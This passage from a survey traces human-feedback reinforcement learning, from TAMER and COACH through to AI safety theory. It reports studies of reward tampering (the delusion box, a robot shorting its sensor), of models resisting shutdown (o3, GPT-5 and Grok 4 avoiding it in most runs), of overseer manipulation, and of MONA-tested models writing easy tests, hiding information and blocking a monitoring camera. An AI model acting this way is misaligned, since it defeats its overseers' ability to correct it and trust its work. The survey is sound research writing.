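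Like Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, these experiments suggest that human reward should be interpreted as a message rather than maximised as a quantity. This explains why a satisfied teacher might stop giving rewards and an impatient one might give them early. People also seem to interpret the punishment of others as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

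People do not always give feedback in the same way, though. When participants judged isolated moves, they used reward and punishment about equally, whereas Sophie's players had given more reward than punishment. When 41 people trained one dog that then performed perfectly for a week of game days, they gradually praised it less. By the end, their praise for correct steps was still well above zero, but looping through the garden no longer clearly gave the dog a net reward.

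The teachers also differed in what they praised. In the 2015 analysis by Ho and colleagues, 17 of the 39 participants mostly rewarded correct moves, while 17 others rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even one leading away from the house. The second group may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A learner that took all praise to mean the move was correct would misinterpret the second group's praise.

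## 2008 to 2018: algorithms that model the human trainer

After Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, several groups kept the reward button but changed how the learner used each press. They built in assumptions about the person pressing it, such as how long people take to react and what standard they judge by.

### TAMER

An ordinary reinforcement learner that receives a reward has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it. A person who sees the robot turn towards the rug can press "bad" before the wheels touch it, because they already know where the turn leads. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used this difference to build a learning method called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). It treats each press as a complete judgment of something the agent has just done.

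The first step is to decide which action prompted the press. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds and modeled longer delays with a probability distribution. Each recent action gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. In one of their tests, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

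The second step is to fit a model of the trainer, written Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback for taking action a in state s. After each press, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual feedback. The model also predicts feedback in similar situations that the trainer has never judged. The algorithm leaves the model unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, since silence can mean inattention as well as satisfaction.

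The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't need to explore at random as long as the trainer is attentive. If it keeps taking a bad action, the trainer's repeated criticism lowers the predicted feedback for that action until another action's prediction is higher, and the agent tries that one instead. This fails when the trainer doesn't know the value of the best action.

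TAMER's agent also doesn't add up the praise it expects later, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. The method assumes that the trainer has already taken each move's consequences into account. Leaving out later praise makes learning much simpler, but the trainer has to supervise the agent move by move, and the agent learns which moves the trainer likes without learning their purpose.

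Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris, where the agent chose where each falling piece would land. Nine people trained agents, and the results come from their third attempt, after two for practice. By the third game, their agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. The other figures in this table are ones other researchers had reported for agents that learned without a trainer.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
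|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other algorithms, but the best of them eventually performed nearly 9,000 times as well. Most trainers stopped giving feedback after the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

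The second test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Knox and Stone compared TAMER agents trained by nineteen people with two versions of Sarsa, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout, but the second caught up after five attempts. Agents taught by the best five trainers beat both versions consistently, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

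### Positive circuits

Ignoring future reward turned out to have a stronger justification than convenience. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) was the first to point out that every earlier project on human reward had discounted the future more heavily than is usual with hand-written rewards. Cobot used γ = 0.7 and Sophie γ = 0.75. A project that trained an artificial arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so praise one second away counted for only 13 percent of its value.

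Knox and Stone explained it by people's generosity. Suppose a trainer gives an average of 0.5 per step, and the agent has found a loop that it can repeat for ever. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

Now suppose that a ten-step path leads to the goal, with the same praise at each step and an extra 5 on arrival. It is worth

0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.3.

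Reaching the goal ends both the task and the praise, so an agent that maximises praise never finishes. To change that, the trainer would have to give more than 49.5 on arrival. At γ = 1 the loop has infinite value, so no bonus is large enough. But at γ = 0.9 the loop is worth only 5 and the path about 5.2, so the agent heads for the goal.

These loops are the *positive circuits* that later trapped the virtual dogs of Ho and colleagues. They depend on trainers giving more praise than blame. Knox and Stone checked for this in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on mountain car. Forty-five had given more praise than blame, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more praise than blame.

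To see what a far-sighted agent would do with such feedback, Knox and Stone used each of the models that TAMER had fitted to the 19 mountain car trainers as the reward function for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried discount factors from 0 to 1 and stopped any attempt that lasted 400 steps. At γ = 1 all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model the car collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Performance at γ = 1 was good early in training and then collapsed as the algorithm got better at collecting praise. The researchers watched five of these cars and saw all five going round in circuits.

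Those trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent, and they might have pressed the keys differently for a far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online therefore taught a simulated robot with a discount factor set from the start. The robot had to cross a 30-square maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Success fell steadily as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Some trainers adapted. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

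Giving only blame would stop the agent from circling, since every extra step would lower its total reward. It would also teach the agent to end the task as quickly as possible, which might mean driving off a cliff. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) instead tried sending a robot that reached the goal straight back to the start, where it could keep earning praise. With the numbers above, repeatedly completing the ten-step path is then worth about 98, against 50 for circling. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, so a trainer who tends to give high rewards does no harm.

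The change worked in the maze. Among 107 trainers, success was similar at every discount factor below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first consistently successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human reward. The robots trained at γ = 0.99 had also learned something about where the goal was. Of the 19 that had mastered the maze, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while none of those trained at γ = 0 or 0.7 did. Part of the advantage on squares off the route may have come from visiting more of them during training.

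In a maze of 30 squares, the algorithm can recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move, but larger tasks don't allow this. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mainly updated squares near the robot, the robot needed 272 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 with the full calculation. All values started at zero and most feedback was praise, so familiar squares soon looked better than unexplored ones, and the robot stayed among them.

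In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. When reaching either the pit or the goal ended the trip, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one, perhaps because it was worse at finding positive circuits. They recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications and long horizons as a subject for research. AI safety researchers had their own reasons for designing approval-directed agents, which are also short-sighted.

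### COACH and policy-dependent feedback

TAMER can adapt as a trainer's standards change, but at any moment it assumes that the score an action deserves in a given situation doesn't depend on what the agent usually does there. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers demand more as an agent improves, but they had not tested it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

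Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. Each dog behaved as described on its first two trips. On the third trip every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step, on a slider from −50 to +50.

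The pattern resembles the advantage (Q − V), an action's gain over the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose a dog can expect a total reward of 2 if it starts across the green, 6 on the detour and 8 on the shortest permitted path. The last column shows the detour's advantage with these invented values.

| First two trips | Mean feedback on the detour's first step | Median | Advantage in the example |
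|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 6 − 2 = +4 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was a decline, which a fixed score for the step can't explain. But the advantage doesn't fit the results perfectly either. An alright dog that went on as before should have received neither praise nor punishment, yet it was punished the most. Perhaps people expected some progress by the third trip. The difference between the alright and good groups was also not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour than that the advantage is the exact formula.

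The advantage does account for other habits of human teachers. It falls to zero once the learner has mastered an action, which fits the silence of Cobot's satisfied users. It is larger for big improvements than for small ones, and teachers can use stronger praise to show which changes matter. They can also praise a halfway step at first and punish it later, once the learner can do better.

MacGlashan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an ordinary actor-critic method, the *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a second program that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH the person takes the critic's place. When a person gives feedback f on action a in state s, the algorithm changes the policy by

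Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of taking the action, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

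Suppose a robot chooses between two moves, θ is the log-odds of the first, and α = 1. If the robot makes the first move half the time, one press of +1 for that move raises its probability from 50 to 62 percent. If the robot already makes that move 90 percent of the time, the same press raises the probability only to 91 percent.

When feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule is a standard way of increasing the expected total reward, and MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a worse policy when the trainer's goal discounts the future, because it gives early and late steps equal weight, as though γ were 1. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies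 each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start. They proved that it converges whether the trainer gives advantages, immediate rewards or simple marks for following the intended policy, as long as the trainer sticks to one of these schemes.

For the robot test, MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer pressed buttons worth +1, −1 or +4 on a game controller. COACH matched each press to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and gave some weight to the actions before that, using a fading record called an *eligibility trace*. For a press of +1 or −1, the weight halved with every half-second further back. For +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use that button to reward a whole sequence of actions.

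The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball, and the other two had to be built up from parts. For one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others.

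Part of the trouble was that TAMER could lose behavior it had already learned. In a test built to show this, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. If TAMER's model had predicted a reward of 10 for staying and 4 for moving, a press worth 1 would lower the prediction for staying, possibly below 4. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer in these tests was one of COACH's designers, who knew which teaching techniques it could use, so the results don't show how well an untrained owner would do.

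### Policy Shaping

A third approach treats feedback as a statement about which action is right. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) comes from a group that included Charles Isbell, one of Cobot's designers, and Andrea Thomaz, who had built Sophie's Kitchen. Their algorithm, Advise, counts how often a teacher has called an action "right" and "wrong". If Δ is the difference between the two counts, and C is the probability that any one label is correct, the probability that the action is right is

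C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give Δ = 2 and a probability of 94 percent. The agent also learns from an ordinary reward function, and Advise multiplies the probabilities from the two sources to choose an action. The teacher's errors can then slow the agent down without permanently misleading it.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards, on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. Advise did best in six of eight tests. However, the teacher was a program that gave wrong labels at a fixed rate, and Advise was given that rate. People's errors are unlikely to be so regular. If a teacher praises a detour and later punishes it because the learner can do better, the two labels cancel out and Advise again estimates a 50 percent chance that the detour is right, although the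 teacher meant something definite both times.

| Method | What it treats praise as | Effect if the teacher praises a detour, then punishes it once the learner knows a better route |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | An amount to collect | Depends on the sum, including any praise still to come |
| TAMER | A sample of the action's score | The predicted score rises, then falls |
| Policy Shaping | Evidence that the action is right | The labels cancel out |
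| COACH | A sign that the action beats current behaviour | The detour becomes more likely, then less likely |

### Learning from images

The original TAMER and COACH relied on features that engineers chose by hand, such as the position of the ball. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model of the trainer with a neural network that took in images from a game. To save the trainer's time, part of the network was first trained to compress and reconstruct images from random play, so human feedback only had to adjust the rest. Each press of a feedback button applied equally to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, and the algorithm kept learning from old feedback between presses. The agent still chose actions based only on the immediate feedback it predicted, without considering later feedback.

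In Atari Bowling, 15 minutes of feedback produced agents that often scored higher than the people who had trained them. Several standard algorithms had learned from the game's score for days and reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Bowling suits TAMER well because a trainer can easily see whether a throw will be good, long before the game awards points for it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH and compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER in Minecraft. Both learned to walk to a gold block, but only Deep COACH learned to patrol the edge of a room steadily. Deep TAMER stopped often and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The patrol is a natural setting for positive circuits. As Arumugam and colleagues note, an ordinary agent with a reward at each corner would stay at one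 corner and keep collecting the reward there.

Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 feedback presses and 10 to 15 minutes per task, and its trainers gave less feedback as it improved. In the walking task, they mostly gave negative feedback for early mistakes, whereas the 46 earlier trainers had been generous with praise. But two of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, did all the training.

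All of these methods need a person to watch the agent as it learns and react within seconds, but the agent needs very little practice. Warnell and colleagues trained their agent in a few thousand steps on equipment no more powerful than a laptop. They contrasted this with a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues had published earlier in 2017, in which people compared recorded clips of behaviour and the agent practised in a simulator for about 10 million steps.

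## 2011 to 2017: AI safety researchers on how learned goals fail

Knox and Stone's cars, which circled to collect praise, ran on simple learning programs. AI safety researchers reached the same problem by asking what an extremely capable learner would do with a reward signal. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, for example, starts with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Much of this work included no experiments, and some of its imaginary agents would need more computation than any machine could supply. But it described the ways a learned goal could go wrong precisely enough for later researchers to look for them in real systems.

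### Probabilities over goals

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a reinforcement learner's only goal is to maximise its expected reward, and that people don't share this goal. For example, a learner rewarded for tidying a desk seeks the reward that usually follows tidying, not the tidy desk that a person wants.

Dewey's alternative was the *value learner*. It has no fixed utility function, which is a rule that gives a number to every possible course of events. Instead it assigns probabilities to many candidate utility functions and picks the action with the highest expected utility across all of them:

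value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h).

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and P(U | h) is the probability, given that history, that U is the right utility function.

Suppose a robot finds a pile of papers on a desk. It assigns a 60 percent probability to a utility function under which throwing them out is worth +10, and 40 percent to one under which it is worth −10. Leaving them is worth 0 either way. Throwing them out immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot can ask the owner first, and interrupting the owner lowers utility by 1, it will throw the papers out only if they are rubbish, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Because asking has the highest expected utility, the robot asks without needing a separate rule.

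The hard part of Dewey's design is choosing P(U | h), the probability of each utility function U given the agent's history h. The agent can learn any utility function, but only if its designers first specify what counts as evidence for one, and a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine their reward. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about the design, explains that the agent can't just switch to an easier goal, because P(U | h) fixes in advance which observations can change those probabilities. This protects the agent only if the designers chose P(U | h) well.

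In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) examined agents that learn their values while they act, and so may have a motive to influence what they learn. Suppose the robot knows a leading question that gets a "yes" 95 percent of the time, whatever the owner wants, and its rule treats every "yes" as proof that the papers are rubbish. The leading question is then worth 9.5, compared with 6 for a neutral one, before subtracting anything for the interruption. A rule that discounted answers to leading questions would remove the advantage, but the designers would have to anticipate every such trick.

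### Agents that deceive themselves

Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box* in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum for good |
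| Goal seeker | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about |

Ring and Orseau worked out when a reinforcement learner will use the box. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box if the probability that one exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may do so at a lower probability. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

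They then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. An agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so it only needs to protect its program. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

These agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to find the box. A real learner that never discovered how to alter its reward would not do so, so the argument is about what happens as agents get better at exploring. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard replied that designers could define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that cares whether the desk is tidy gains nothing from a false picture of a tidy desk. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard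 thought an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treated the CoastRunners boat, the delusion box and the misunderstood teacher as cases of one problem, in which the reward an agent observes can differ from the true reward. Each state s has a true reward, R(s), and an observed reward, C(R(s)), where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

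Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can solve this problem. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward R is replaced by 1 − R and the corruption hides the difference. An agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The robot has no more reason to suspect the reward for showering than the reward for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar reversal to show that we can't tell a person's goals from the opposite goals by observing their behaviour.

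Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which an agent does almost as badly as possible, even when it assumes that only a few states are corrupt and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. For example, if the agent's reward reading is false in the shower, it learns about the shower's reward only while standing there, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy was richer feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q states distort what the agent observes, it can learn a state's true reward from one state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q others, because the majority must be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't meet this condition if there is any corruption. The researchers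 thought that careful human evaluations in the laboratory could meet it, as could stories that convey what people value.

The majority rule works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but fails if people make the same mistake about the shower wherever the robot asks them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that errors by human judges probably need different assumptions.

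When richer feedback isn't available, they suggested *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. This helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. They tested it on a small grid with one corrupt square that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good squares, each worth 0.9, ordinary Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With only one good square, its true reward fell to 0.05.

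### Teaching as a game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) started from two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, but it could learn to get coffee for itself instead. The person is also trying to make coffee efficiently, not to teach, so the robot never learns where the spare beans are.

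"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows, so both gain when the person teaches θ to the robot.

In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, the person's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less to begin with, but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. A good teacher therefore departs from the expert behaviour that most inverse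 reinforcement learning assumes. In tests with 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots learned more from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones, though a program played the person in these tests.

### The off switch

The same team applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch.

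If asking carries no penalty in the example of the robot and the papers, and the owner never makes a mistake, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 2 for acting and 0 for switching off. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of asking minus the value of its next best option, or 6 − 2 = 4. In general, with a perfectly rational person, this incentive equals the smaller of the expected loss prevented by the person's veto and the expected gain from their permission. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both the plan being good and the plan being bad.

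Real people make mistakes. The last two columns below assume an owner who gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time | Best choice with the second owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | Ask |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Act |

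A confident robot thus bypasses a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that sometimes it should. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off as a fine balance. In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

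Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the result requires the robot's probabilities to be correct. Programming errors are among the main reasons for having an off switch, but if one makes the robot 95 percent sure that important papers are rubbish, it throws them out without asking.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot always takes the risky action and ignores any order to shut down. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in the rest. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations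 in which the switch works, the person is exposed to the same loss again. Carey recommended looking for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified piece of code rather than on an entire set of beliefs.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether this conditional deference is desirable or a flaw. Later proofs have made the conditions more exact. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that such a robot accepts shutdown, including that the person never requests it unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the person has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Even then, it may not be uncertain enough, as the 95 percent row of the table shows.

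In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how far the general worry that AI agents will resist shutdown is justified. Staying on helps with many goals, but an agent may also value people's wishes, so it won't necessarily resist. Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence about cases where the order and its reasons are clear.

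A hand-written reward can also be evidence of what its author wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that interprets its reward function based on the situations its engineer had in mind. If the engineer was thinking of maps with only grass and dirt, the reward function gives no information about lava. A robot that plans cautiously across all the rewards the engineer might have meant will therefore avoid lava if it later encounters it. This guards against omissions, but the robot has to know which situations the engineer considered.

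### Approval in place of goals

In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that chooses actions by their predicted approval rather than their predicted outcomes. In *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, the agent estimates how an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is nearly the same rule that TAMER's agent followed, except that Christiano's agent predicts careful judgments, most of which the overseer never has to make, instead of quick key presses.

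The main advantage Christiano claimed is that mistakes do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, whereas an agent with a careless overseer would merely do careless work, unless the overseer approved of concealment. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up from about a year later, applies the same reasoning to shutdown. The agent shuts down if the overseer would rate shutting down highly, even if the agent predicts that staying on would be more useful.

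Actions are also easier to judge than whole futures. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to know which box is the better bet given what the agent knows, not where the diamond is. As agents improve, they could help the overseer judge more capable successors.

The overseer's ratings have to penalise a fatal mistake far more than unnecessary caution. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses however terrible a collapse would be.

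Christiano also listed several objections. The agent acts only on ideas that look good to both it and the overseer, so a weak overseer may make it much less useful. It might need goal-directed parts to predict approval well, which would bring back the original danger. If developers train it on real ratings, it may learn to propose actions that distort the overseer's judgment as soon as the overseer looks at them. Some safety researchers considered this problem fatal. Even with a week and some AI assistants, an overseer might not understand enough to judge well.

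In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a later version of this idea, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA). Like TAMER, MONA ignores later rewards. It trains each action only on the immediate reward and the overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. If an early step sets up a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, the later reward from the trick doesn't reinforce that step.

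Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so its reward went up while its programs got worse. In another, a model assessing loan applications learned to disguise and pass on information it wasn't supposed to use. In the third, an agent in a grid world learned to block the camera that was monitoring it. MONA prevented these behaviors in all three settings, even though the overseer could not detect them.

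The researchers designed these settings to contain a multi-step trick, and MONA doesn't protect against single-step tricks. It also can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of the first step. Christiano had expected a weak overseer to reduce usefulness in this way.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, restated many of these concerns as research problems for ordinary machine learning. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. This is a form of delusion box that doesn't require superintelligence. The paper lists this kind of reward hacking alongside harmful side effects, unsafe exploration, unfamiliar situations and *scalable oversight*.

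Scalable oversight was the problem of training a system when the real test of its work takes too much time or effort to apply often. The best measure of the robot's cleaning might be the owner's opinion after hours of inspection, but training would have to rely mostly on a quicker check, such as whether the owner can see any dirt. One proposal was *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its true reward for only a small fraction of its experience and learns to estimate the rest. In 2016 the main constraint was people's time. Later researchers also used the term for work that people could not judge even with unlimited time.

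The work of these years contains at least seven predictions that researchers could check against trained systems.

| Source | Predicted failure | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau | An agent that can alter its own reward signal will do so | A system edits the program that scores it instead of doing the task |
| Everitt and colleagues | Training on a partly false reward leads an agent to the places where it is false | Measured reward keeps rising while independently judged quality falls |
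| Everitt and colleagues | Extra feedback can't correct an error that all judges share | Adding more raters with the same bias leaves the bias in the trained system |
| Armstrong | An agent that learns its values from people will influence what they teach it | A system changes users' stated preferences in ways that make its task easier |
| Carey | An agent that is wrongly confident about its goal will override correction | A system continues after a clear order to stop, because its learned goal favours continuing |
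| Christiano | Training on approval produces work that misleads the judge | Judges approve more of a system's answers, but no more of the answers are correct |
| Amodei and colleagues | Training on cheap checks neglects whatever only expensive checks reveal | Work passes routine review and fails a thorough inspection |

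## 2000 to 2018: machine ethics and whose judgements to learn

In the off-switch game and similar models, each robot serves one person, whose wishes are correct by definition. Researchers in machine ethics could not assume this, because they wanted machines to treat everyone rightly. They had to decide where a machine's moral standards should come from and, if they came from people's judgements, which people to ask.

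### Programmed principles and learned cases

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished two ways of giving a machine moral standards. In a *top-down* design, engineers choose a moral theory or a set of rules and program it in. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine learns its standards from examples. Anyone can inspect programmed rules, but the rules can conflict, and nobody can write one for every situation. A machine that learns from examples may cope better with new situations, but its designers may not know what it has learned. Arnold and Scheutz note that the choice often depends on whether people want only good behaviour from a system or also want it to represent what it is doing and why.

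GenEth learns from cases but produces a written rule. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue in *GenEth* that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that machines should make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In their main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist gives each option a whole number for every relevant duty, positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth then subtracts the worse option's numbers from the better one's.

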